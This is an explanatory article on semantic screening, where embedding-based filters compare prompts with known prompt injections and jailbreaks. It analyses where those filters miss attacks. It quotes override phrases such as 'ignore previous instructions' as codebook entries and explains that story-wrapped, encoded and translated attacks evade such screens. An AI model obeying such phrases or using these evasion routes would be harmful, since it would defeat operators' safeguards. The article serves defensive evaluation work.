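# Blind spots of sentence-embedding models in security screening, and whether combining models reduces them

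## How a filter compares a prompt with known attacks

A sentence-embedding model converts text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines and document-sorting tools use these models, and since about 2023 some operators of AI systems have also used them for security. In this method, called semantic screening, a filter computes the vector of each incoming prompt and blocks the prompt if its vector is close to those of known attacks. Semantic screening catches many attacks that no list of forbidden words would catch, but it misses others that a human reader would recognise at once. Some of these misses fall into identifiable classes of attack, called blind spots, which the filter lets through far more often than its average miss rate suggests. Whether several embedding models together have fewer blind spots than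 one depends on how a single model computes its vector and how the filter uses it.

### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

These attacks target large language models (LLMs), programs that continue a text piece by piece and that companies build into chatbots, coding tools and office software. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any attached documents as one stream of text. Gakh (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*, argues that this arrangement makes LLMs vulnerable to prompt injection. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but in a prompt both are written in human language.

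A prompt injection is text intended to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The attacker may type it in directly or, in an indirect injection, plant it in a web page or file that the model will process later. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) gives the example of a tool that translates plain-language requests into database queries, where a user asks for a harmless ranking and appends a command that fetches usernames and passwords. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Filters usually keep examples of both in the same store, and the word "attack" covers either.

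### From text to a vector

The embedding model, or embedder, first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several. Each token has a starting vector learned in training.

The encoder, a stack of processing layers, then adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens around it. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) gives the example of "apple", which gets one vector in a text about fruit and another in a text about the technology company. The encoder outputs a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, … hₙ, one per token, so a longer prompt produces more vectors.

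A filter needs one vector of constant length, and pooling supplies it. The commonest method is the plain average, which Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, write as

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Some models instead keep only the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Whichever method a model uses, its output is the same size for every input. The small open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers, gte-large produces 1,024 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

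Representing a text of any length as one vector can weaken the signal from a short attack in a long message. Ten hostile tokens in a message of a thousand make up only one hundredth of the terms in the average, although the dilution is not exactly proportional because the encoder has already mixed the tokens' vectors with one another. AISIX is a gateway, which is software that sits between an application and the LLM and passes requests along. According to API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, part of the AISIX manual, the gateway scores the messages of a conversation one by one because unrelated history could dilute the score of a short violation.

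To compare two vectors u and v, most filters use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Two vectors in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the embedder scales every vector to length 1, as many do, the score is just the dot product.

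Why should similar texts point in similar directions at all? The usual reason is contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a sentence and its paraphrase, or a sentence and its translation. In each training step the model embeds a batch of such pairs. For a text with vector a, whose true partner has vector p, a standard form of the training loss is

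L = −log [ exp(a · p / T) / Σⱼ exp(a · tⱼ / T) ]

The sum runs over the partner and all the competing texts tⱼ in the batch, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near texts from far ones. The loss falls when a moves closer to its partner than to the competitors. Over millions of training steps, this pulls partners together and pushes other texts apart.

The formula measures similarity, not harm or intent. What counts as similar depends on the pairs of texts used to train the embedding model, and for a general-purpose model it is mostly shared subject matter. A security trainer's question about an attack may well have an embedding close to that of the attack itself. Two attacks with the same aim but entirely different settings may never have been paired in training, so training may have done little to bring their embeddings closer together.

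### Three designs for the decision

The most direct design keeps the vectors of known attacks in a list, the codebook, and looks for the nearest one. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, define the score of a prompt x as

s(x) = max over c in C of f(x) · c

where f(x) is the prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and C is the codebook. The filter blocks x if s(x) ≥ τ, a threshold that the operator picks. Their codebook began as 15,237 English attack prompts from a public dataset. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, then kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing safety classifiers confirmed it as unsafe, which left 13,811. To set τ they tried a range of values on prompts reserved for the purpose and took the one that caught the most attacks while blocking at most 1% of harmless prompts.

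This cleaning matters because only the nearest entry counts towards the score. A single harmless sentence left in the codebook is therefore enough to make the filter block every prompt that resembles it.

A centroid screen replaces the list with its average, m = (c₁ + … + c_N) / N, and blocks a prompt whose distance from it, ‖f(x) − m‖, is below some radius. It needs only one comparison per prompt, however many attacks went into the average, but it assumes that the attacks form one cluster. If they form several, the average falls between them.

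An operator can also compare a prompt with harmless ones. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures the shift in embedding between clean prompts and candidate prompts, and fits statistical distributions to decide which shifts look suspicious. *Jailbreak 防护*, a Chinese-language guide to jailbreak protection in the open-source request router vLLM Semantic Router, describes using both known attacks and harmless examples. The router compares a message's similarity to stored jailbreaks with its similarity to harmless examples, and by default reacts when the similarity to jailbreaks is higher by 0.10.

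The remaining common design trains a classifier on the embeddings of prompts that people have labelled as malicious or harmless. In its simplest form, logistic regression, the classifier learns a weight for each entry of the vector, collected in w, and a constant b. It then computes

z = w · f(x) + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and blocks the prompt if p reaches a threshold, 0.25 by default in Reflex-Guard. Cosine similarity gives every entry of the vector the same standing, whereas a classifier can learn that some directions bear on malice and others do not. In exchange it needs a good supply of harmless examples and a training run.

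### A worked example

A codebook screen takes only a few lines of code. In the conference talk *Guardrails Gone Wild*, Chamorro, head of security at the cloud company Together AI, stores three phrases ("ignore previous instructions", "reveal system prompt" and "bypass safety") and flags any text whose similarity to one of them exceeds 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the embedder produces four numbers per text and the three phrases have the invented vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The screen then receives four prompts, whose vectors are also invented.

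| Prompt | Kind | Vector | Highest similarity | Decision at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Disregard what you heard earlier" | attack (paraphrase) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.90 | blocked |
| The same demand inside a long story | attack | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | let through |
| "What does 'ignore previous instructions' mean in this security report?" | harmless | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | blocked |
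| "When does the museum open on Sunday?" | harmless | (0, 0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.28 | let through |

The paraphrase shares almost no words with the stored phrase, but the screen catches it, as it is designed to. The attack in the story gets through because its vector mostly reflects the story. The question about the security report is harmless, but its vector is very close to that of the phrase it quotes.

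Recall is the share of attacks that the screen catches, here one of two, or 50%. The miss rate is the share it misses, also 50%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the screen blocks, again one of two, or 50%. Many papers also report precision, the share of blocked prompts that are attacks, which is also 50% here.

These figures change with the threshold. At 0.85, the screen lets the security question through and still blocks the paraphrase, so the FPR drops to zero and recall stays at 50%. At 0.35, it catches both attacks but still blocks the security question. No threshold classifies all four prompts correctly, because one attack scores 0.40, lower than a harmless prompt at 0.80.

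The AUC (area under the curve) measures this overlap without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if there are two attacks and two harmless prompts, and the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, the AUC is 0.75. Recall at 1% FPR tends to be more informative for a working filter, because even at that rate a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

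A filter that compares prompts with a centroid can miss a word-for-word copy of a stored attack. The embeddings of the same three phrases are at right angles to one another, so the cosine between their average and any one of them is 1/√3, about 0.58, which is below the same threshold of 0.7.

Published metrics also need careful reading. Ayub and Majumdar trained classifiers on embeddings of 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and report an AUC of 0.764 and precision and recall of 0.867 for the best one. These figures cannot all measure how well it detects attacks. A classifier that caught 86.7% of attacks at that precision would have an FPR of about 4% and therefore an AUC of at least 0.83. The published recall is probably an average over malicious and harmless prompts, so the share of attacks caught is unknown.

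### From Rebuff and Vigil to current gateways

Two open-source tools brought the codebook design to LLM security in 2023. Pienaar and Anver presented Rebuff in May, with four layers: pattern rules, an LLM to inspect the prompt, a database of embeddings of past attacks, and a canary, a secret word that the tool adds to the operator's instructions. If the canary appeared in the model's output, the prompt had extracted those instructions, and Rebuff stored its embedding to recognise similar prompts later.

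Vigil, by Adam Swanda, came with ready-made sets of embedded attacks. In a sample result from Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the stored text nearest to the prompt "Ignore previous instructions" is the identical sentence, at a distance (one minus cosine similarity) of almost zero. Next come versions that replace "previous" with "earlier" (0.032), "prior" (0.045) and "preceding" (0.071). Rebuff's own page calls it a prototype, and Swanda described Vigil in much the same way in Help Net Security's article *Vigil*.

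Commercial gateways now offer the technique as a standard setting. In AISIX, an operator writes a few deny examples, and the gateway blocks any message whose similarity to one of them reaches the threshold. If the operator adds allow examples, a message must also resemble an approved topic. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes the same two lists and a log-only mode that lets operators check for false positives before they start blocking. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* documents a filter that runs a small MiniLM embedder locally. NeMo Guardrails' *Jailbreak detection* lists two methods, one of which is a classifier that takes embeddings as input.

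API7 sets no default threshold for AISIX because, it says, "a similarity score means something only against the embedding model that produced it". API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a test on 1 September 2026 that ran 250 prompts through five embedding models. With English examples and English prompts, the highest score for any harmless and unrelated request was 0.198 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 on Google's gemini-embedding-001. Of all the harmless prompts, a threshold of 0.55 blocked none on the OpenAI model and 55% on the Google model. The test had only 40 harmless prompts for each model and language, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) also points out that the score is not the probability that a prompt is malicious.

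WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* has the same default threshold, 0.65, for all the embedding providers it supports, though WSO2 advises adjusting it after watching real traffic. Its sample configuration uses text-embedding-3-small, the model on which the median attack in API7's English test scored 0.448. The default would therefore have let through at least half the attacks in that test. Other deny phrases would give other scores, but an operator who kept the default could have a filter that runs without error and stops very little. If a filter combines several embedders, each needs its own calibration.

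### What operators gain over keyword rules

Semantic screens were meant to improve on keyword rules, which search a prompt for forbidden words or character patterns. Kong, for example, presents its semantic version as an extension of *AI Prompt Guard*, which matches messages against regular expressions, a notation for such patterns. Rules are fast and predictable, and they use little compute. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they are also very precise on attack vocabulary that the rule writers already know. But they can miss reworded attacks, since a rule for "ignore" does not match "disregard".

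Gakh measured the difference with test prompts that tried to extract an application's hidden instructions. The pattern rules in Vigil and Rebuff caught every prompt with a plain "ignore" phrase but none of the bare requests without one. Vigil's embedding lookup caught 99.7% of the bare requests when it flagged anything within a distance of 0.2 from a stored attack, and 86.3% at a stricter 0.17. Gakh chose 0.17 because the farthest plain "ignore" attack lay at 0.1695 and the nearest harmless prompt at 0.1742. The test included so few harmless prompts that even this very thin margin may be luck.

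API7's test had a similar result. At thresholds that blocked no more than 5% of harmless prompts, all five embedders caught all 15 near paraphrases of English deny examples. Recall was lower for attempts worded less like the examples, and much lower on most of the models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models with 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts each. With a keyword filter in place, about 42% of the prompts succeeded against the worst-affected model. An embedding lookup did better overall, though 25 to 30% of the prompts still succeeded against the larger models, and it did worse than a second LLM that checked each answer.

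Operators accept a weaker check than that because it is faster and cheaper. Ahmed and colleagues' filter uses an embedder with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and takes 37.6 milliseconds per prompt, most of it spent on embedding. Llama Guard 2, an LLM that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, takes 255 milliseconds. AISIX keeps the vectors of its examples in memory and normally needs one embedding request per check, however many messages the conversation has. Keyword rules are even cheaper, and API7 recommends them wherever an exact match is enough.

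The codebook is also easy to update. An operator who learns of a new attack can embed it and add it within seconds, with no retraining. But because the score s(x) is a maximum over the codebook, a new entry can raise a prompt's score and never lower it, whether the prompt is an attack or harmless. When Alanova and colleagues compared a quarter of their codebook with the whole of it, recall on English attacks rose from 94.8% to 98.1% and the FPR rose from 63% to 80%, though at a threshold far too low for any working filter. An operator who keeps adding attacks without adjusting the threshold will block more and more legitimate users.

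## Whether attacks lie together in embedding space

Semantic screening rests on three premises:

1. The embedding preserves intent, so a request to do harm and a harmless question about the same subject get different vectors.
2. Attacks lie closer to one another than to harmless prompts.
3. The stored attacks cover the region where new attacks will fall.

How much a filter relies on the second premise, that attacks lie together in embedding space, depends on its design. Alanova and colleagues start from the hypothesis that malicious intent forms "a connected region in semantic space", and a centroid screen does need something like that. A codebook screen can work even if attacks lie in hundreds of separate pockets, as long as each new attack is close to a stored one and harmless prompts are not.

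### Whether the embedding preserves intent

A search engine could reasonably return the same article for the question "How do phishing emails fool people?" and the request "Write a phishing email that fools people". If an embedder's training data pair both texts with that article, training also moves their embeddings closer to each other. The developers of a general-purpose model have little reason to include examples that push them apart.

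Negation is a convenient test of how much meaning an embedding keeps, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1 and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether leading open embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, which means roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in 52% of cases on average. Even among pairs rated above 0.8, it was closer in about 23%.

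In one pair, people rated the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 for similarity. Of nine embedders, eight put the first headline closer to its own negation than to the second headline, and the ninth scored the two equally. Shared wording may explain part of this result, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all of the original's words while the paired sentence uses different ones. Favoring shared wording is itself a problem for a security filter, since people who discuss an attack often quote it.

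Embedders have even more trouble with meaning that a reader has to infer. *Position* (2025) compared leading embedders with a simple method based only on which words two texts contain. The embedders did only marginally better on tasks that depended on implied meaning.

Some newer embedders accept an instruction along with the text, so an operator might request a vector that represents the writer's aim, but the instruction may not have that effect. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) found in controlled tests that similarity of meaning could dominate the search results whatever relation the instruction specified.

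The missing distinctions may still be present in the vector, with too little weight in the cosine. Cao's remedy relies on this. For each entry k of the vector, Cao measured the average amount v̄ₖ by which that entry makes a paraphrase score higher than a negation, and then gave it the weight

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

where a sets how strongly the weights favour negation over other information. The embedders then distinguished negated sentences significantly better, without any retraining. *CG-Probes* (2026) proposes a related method for guardrails on patients' questions. It pairs texts on the same topic that differ in their grade on a guardrail scale, subtracts one vector from the other and averages the differences over many pairs. The topic largely cancels, which leaves a direction that tracks the grade. The first premise is therefore weaker for a codebook than for a trained classifier.

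Neither kind of filter can recover context that the embedder never received. "Forward this thread to Anna" is an ordinary request when the user types it and an injection when a stranger hides it in an email, but the embedder produces the same vector for both because the text is identical.

### Whether attacks separate from harmless prompts

Ayub and Majumdar tested the second premise in 2024, in what they believed was the first study of its kind. They embedded their 467,057 prompts with text-embedding-3-small, gte-large and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions by three methods. None of the plots showed a clear separation between attacks and harmless prompts. This is limited evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be well apart in the full space. One of the methods, principal component analysis, keeps the two directions in which the vectors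 vary most, and here those two held only 24 to 27% of the variation.

Their classifiers used every entry of the vectors. Logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary, reached an AUC of 0.608 to 0.637, depending on the embedder. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.730 to 0.764. Its F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.851 to 0.867. The forest's lead would make sense if the attacks lay in many pockets.

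Arithmetic gives a likely value for the share of attacks that the best forest caught. Suppose that its published recall of 0.870 is an average weighted by the numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and that the AUC comes from the forest's yes-or-no decisions. With R for the recall on attacks and F for the FPR,

0.235 R + 0.765 (1 − F) = 0.870
(R + 1 − F) / 2 = 0.764

The solution is R ≈ 0.56 and F ≈ 0.04. These values imply an average precision of 86.6%, close to the published 86.65%, so the assumptions are probably right. If they are, the best forest missed about 44% of the attacks and blocked about 4% of the harmless prompts.

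Even that may be too optimistic for new attacks, because Ayub and Majumdar split their prompts randomly into training and test sets. Before they removed duplicates, about 97% of the prompts came from a single public dataset. Attackers copy and adapt each other's work, so a random split tends to put near-copies in both sets, and a classifier can then score well by recognising a template it has already seen.

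*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Akhi built 5,441 synthetic prompts and trained a language model to classify them. On a random split, the model classified every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of the training data, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt malicious.

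A classifier can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on a random remainder, the AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets held only attacks and five held only harmless prompts, so the source was often enough to tell whether a prompt was an attack.

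Neither Akhi nor Fomin used a fixed sentence-embedding model, so the drop for one could be larger or smaller. But any classifier can rely on the same shortcut if its input carries traces of style and format. Released products have the problem too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured the overlap between one detector's published training data and the benchmark that its supporters cite.

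The most informative test of sentence embeddings is in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, by Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA (2025). They pooled three datasets into 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and kept a random fifth for testing. They tried four embedders with several kinds of detector, then ran their two preferred detectors, random forests using Snowflake and NVE5 embeddings, on two public datasets.

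| Test set | Snowflake: recall | Snowflake: FPR | NVE5: recall | NVE5: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own random fifth | 78% | 0.9% | 76% | 0.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 96% | 0.4% | 99.7% | 14.3% |
| ToxicChat | 19% | 0.2% | 70% | 4.6% |

The Snowflake forest had an F1 of 0.83 on the random fifth, 0.96 on JailbreakHub and 0.28 on ToxicChat. Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three, but it comes from the same research paper as about nine tenths of their pooled data, so the forest's training data probably included many similar prompts. ToxicChat consists of real conversations from another source, and there the forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks. The threshold may explain some of those misses, since the FPR also fell and a lower threshold would have caught more. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught 81% of the same jailbreaks at an FPR of 2.0%, so they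 were recognisable.

Galinkin and Sablotny also tested a nearest-neighbour lookup, which labels a prompt harmless or hostile to match the most similar stored example. With the best of the four embedders, it had an F1 of 0.79 on the random fifth and caught 88% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 3.1%. Attacks from familiar sources therefore tend to have other attacks as their nearest neighbours. The ToxicChat result suggests that this may not hold for attacks from unfamiliar sources.

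Smaller studies add little evidence. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) applied a similar design, with MiniLM as the embedder, to only 509 prompts, so an FPR of 1% means at most five harmless prompts were flagged. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.998 for a linear classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The classifier's input was the average of a small language model's token vectors. If that average is enough to tell the two sets apart, they probably differ in vocabulary.

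The choice of harmless prompts can matter as much as the choice of attacks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measured signals inside a language model and found that harmful prompts stood out clearly from everyday requests, but less so from the harmless prompts in the benchmark JailbreakBench. Many of those touch on sensitive subjects, such as one asking for an email that prompts a user for login credentials. An embedder is likely to have the same difficulty, since such prompts share topic and wording with attacks. A service for security staff or doctors would receive many of them, so a filter that works well on general traffic could block far more of its legitimate users.

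### The shared mean direction

Many embedding models produce vectors that all point partly in the same direction, whatever the text. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, write each embedding as e = μ + d, where μ is the average embedding over a large sample of texts and d is the part that distinguishes one text from the rest. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, μ would be close to zero. Ren and colleagues computed μ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and among the five models they examined most closely, its length ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.85 for a large model of the E5 family.

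The effect on cosine similarity follows from multiplying out the product of two embeddings of length 1:

e₁ · e₂ = ‖μ‖² + μ · d₁ + μ · d₂ + d₁ · d₂

For randomly chosen texts, the last three terms average out to zero, so the average similarity of two unrelated texts is ‖μ‖². This is 0.04 for the MiniLM model and 0.72 for the E5 model. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports direct measurements of this average on five models, with values from 0.36 to 0.81. The lowest value, for nomic-embed-text-v1, agrees with the result from Ren and colleagues, who give the length of μ for that model as 0.59, which squares to 0.35.

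A threshold of 0.7 is therefore hard to reach on MiniLM. On E5 it would block almost everything, because the highest of thousands of scores would nearly always exceed it. Differences in μ may also explain much of the gap API7 found between embedders' scores for unrelated requests.

The term μ · d₁ varies from prompt to prompt, so an operator cannot correct for the shared direction just by raising the threshold. A prompt whose vector lies unusually close to the shared direction scores higher against stored attacks in general, so a harmless prompt can outscore a real attack. A centroid screen has a similar weakness because the average of the known attacks also contains μ, so its score partly measures how typical a text is.

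The correction is to estimate μ from ordinary text, subtract it from every vector, including those in the codebook, and scale the result back to length 1:

e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

Unrelated texts then score about 0. On the E5 model, a raw score of 0.86, halfway between 0.72 and 1, becomes roughly 0.5. The operator must then recalibrate the threshold.

The measured gains are small. Ren and colleagues tested a close variant, which removes only the part of each vector that lies along μ, on a large multilingual benchmark for embedders. It clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it for none, although they had deliberately added models with a large μ. On the five models, average scores over all tasks changed by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. Whitening, a stronger correction that evens out the variation in every direction, lowered all five scores, by as much as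 5.18 points.

Those tasks were unrelated to security. Liang and colleagues found that the subtraction raised the AUC of all three harmful-text classifiers they tested, but they used one embedder and a small dataset. Subtraction also cannot add information about intent. The question about phishing and the request for a phishing email lose the same μ, and what remains of each vector is still mostly about phishing.

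### Whether stored attacks cover new ones

The third premise depends as much on the collection of attacks as on the embedder. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled 4,663 attack templates by technique, such as imitating a system message or inventing a reason to comply. They removed the malicious request from each template and embedded what was left. They then clustered the vectors without using the labels, to see whether attacks that used the same technique ended up together.

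Instructing the embedder to represent construction helped here, a more encouraging result than in *Your Prompt Should Do More*. Agreement between clusters and techniques rose from 0.36 to 0.51 for the same embedder, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the agreement held mainly within each benchmark. Pairs of templates that used the same techniques shared a cluster in 98% of cases when both came from the same benchmark and in 0.3% when they came from different ones.

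Random pairs shared a cluster 15% of the time, but these include pairs from the same benchmark, which exaggerates the contrast. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that each benchmark's wording still affects where its templates lie. An operator who fills a codebook from one public collection may therefore cover that collection's style but miss the same techniques in other words. The study did not compare templates with harmless prompts or apply a blocking threshold, so it does not show how many attacks a filter would miss for this reason. Alanova and colleagues' English results are consistent with Damianakis and Psounis's conclusion, as the AUC was 0.993 on a dataset of templated attacks and 0.615 on a more diverse one.

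A few training examples can close a gap in coverage once someone has found it. Akhi added 24 examples of two of the missing attack types to the training data, and performance on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more examples of the old types nor a larger model made a comparable difference. The prompts were synthetic, so the 24 examples probably resembled the test prompts more closely than real attacks resemble each other.

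### Which premise fails for which attack

All three premises hold well enough for a reworded copy of a known attack, and semantic screening works as intended. An attack that uses an unfamiliar technique breaks the third premise, and the obvious remedy is to add examples of it to the codebook. An encoded or translated attack can break the same premise even when the codebook contains the original, if the embedder places the altered version far from it.

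The first premise is less likely to hold when a harmful request is set inside a story or a professional pretext, because much of the vector may reflect the setting. Adding such a prompt to the codebook helps against close copies, but it can also make the filter block harmless stories with the same setting. The second premise fails for plain harmful requests on subjects that people also ask about innocently. The attack and the harmless question are close together in embedding space, so a codebook threshold low enough to catch the attack will often block the harmless question too.

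## What counts as a blind spot, and how to measure it

To find blind spots, an evaluator sorts the test attacks into families by a feature an attacker can reproduce, such as an encoding, a language or a type of story, and looks for families with a miss rate far above the average. The evaluator then has to find the cause, because different causes can produce the same low score, and a fix for one may do harm if the cause is another.

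### Four kinds of miss

A coverage miss occurs when the codebook contains nothing similar to the attack. To test for it, the evaluator adds a few examples of the attack's family to the codebook, resets the threshold to keep the FPR constant, and scores the rest of the family again. If recall rises sharply, the lack of examples caused the misses.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a detector called MTK, which compares each prompt with stored examples using an LLM's internal activations instead of a sentence embedding. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of a family of jailbreaks that end in a machine-generated suffix. After the researchers replaced 200 of its 800 stored malicious examples with jailbreaks from that family, it caught every test attack. When they used ordinary malicious prompts as the replacements instead, recall stayed at 0.2%.

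The repair lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall on the suffix family fell too. In a codebook screen, where new entries never lower a score, the loss of recall would come from the higher threshold needed to hold the FPR steady. In both cases, the evaluator has to rescore every family after a repair.

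In a representation miss, the codebook contains an attack with the same meaning, but the embedder gives the new version a distant vector. The evaluator can check this by storing the plain version of an attack, which scores 1 against itself, and scoring a disguised version. If the disguised version falls below the threshold and its score recovers once the evaluator removes the disguise, the embedder caused the miss. Ahmed and colleagues decode encoded prompts before embedding them because these prompts resemble harmless content in the embedding space.

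A calibration miss is an attack that scores higher than almost all harmless prompts but still below the threshold. Evaluators can find these misses by varying the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix family at an FPR of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Both rates are too high for many operators, but the attacks clearly scored higher than most harmless traffic.

When Alanova and colleagues tested sentence embeddings on one English test set, a threshold of 0.60 caught 98.7% of attacks and blocked 0.4% of harmless prompts. Their single threshold for all languages, 0.66, appears to have caught 91.9%. If so, about 7% of attacks got through only because the threshold was stricter than needed to meet a 1% limit on false positives.

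An overlap miss is an attack that lies among harmless prompts, so that no threshold separates them. In this case, the attack family's AUC against harmless prompts on the same topics will be close to 0.5. Alanova and colleagues found a similar result on NVIDIA's Aegis, their more diverse English dataset, where the AUC was about 0.62. The threshold that best balanced the two errors caught 49.9% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 29.3% of the harmless ones. At 1% FPR, the filter caught only 3.3% of the unsafe prompts. Adding codebook entries would not help much in such a case, because each one would also match the harmless prompts around it.

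One attack can fit more than one of these descriptions. If a disguise moves a stored attack into a region full of harmless text, the result is both a representation miss and an overlap miss. Removing the disguise before embedding would fix that miss, but it would not help with an undisguised harmful request that overlaps with innocent questions. The evaluator should therefore try the representation test before concluding that an attack cannot be separated from harmless text.

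### Attacks outside a filter's purpose

A filter can also seem to have a blind spot when evaluators test it on something it was not built to detect. Fomin scored several released detectors separately on each type of attack. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught every attempt to extract a secret password but none of the plain harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 15.2% of the extraction attempts.

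Both detectors did roughly what their training prepared them for. A plain harmful request contains no injected instruction for one to detect, and a request for a password contains no dangerous subject matter for the other. An operator who installs only one still has a gap, but the remedy is to add a second filter with a different purpose, since adjusting the first is unlikely to help.

Alanova and colleagues' result on Aegis may partly be an example of this. Their codebook came from a dataset of prompt injections, but Aegis is a content-safety dataset, so many of its unsafe prompts probably contain no injection or jailbreak. Evaluators should write down what the filter is meant to catch before sorting the test attacks, and report anything outside that purpose separately.

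### Recall by family

The basic measurement is recall at a fixed FPR, calculated for each family. Tehabsim and colleagues write the threshold as

τ(α) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) over harmless prompts

where α is the share of harmless prompts that the operator is willing to block. With α = 0.01, 99% of the harmless scores lie at or below τ. Recall for a family A is then

R_A(α) = (number of attacks x in A with s(x) > τ(α)) / |A|

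where |A| is the number of attacks in the family. All families share one threshold, since a working filter does not know which family a prompt belongs to.

The evaluator should report recall and s(x), the similarity to the nearest stored attack. If a family's scores cluster just under the threshold, the misses are probably due to calibration. If they are no higher than the scores of unrelated text, the cause is more likely coverage or representation, which the tests above can distinguish.

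Overall recall is an average of the family recalls, weighted by each family's share of the test attacks. A small family can therefore disappear in it. Suppose a test has 10,000 attacks, and 300 of them belong to a family that the filter misses entirely:

| Family | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed family | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,700 | 9,500 | 97.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

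The filter catches 95% of attacks overall but misses every attack of one kind, which makes up 3% of the test set and accounts for 300 of the 500 misses. The evaluator chose that 3% share, and it can be different in real use. An attacker who discovers the gap will send more attacks of that kind. If they come to make up half of all attacks, overall recall falls to 49% with no change to the filter.

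The AUC hides the gap even better. It is also a weighted average over families, if the harmless prompts stay the same. With an AUC of 0.99 on the other attacks and 0.5 on the missed family, the total is

0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.975

An AUC of 0.975 would pass for an excellent result, although the filter does no better than guessing on one family.

A family's own AUC can also be misleading. The AUC is recall averaged over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and the FPRs below 1%, where a working filter has to operate, are only a hundredth of that range. A family with zero recall at 1% FPR can therefore still have an AUC of 0.99. The suffix attacks that MTK almost entirely missed on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.918. Most of them scored higher than about 90% of harmless prompts but lower than the top few per cent, where the threshold lay.

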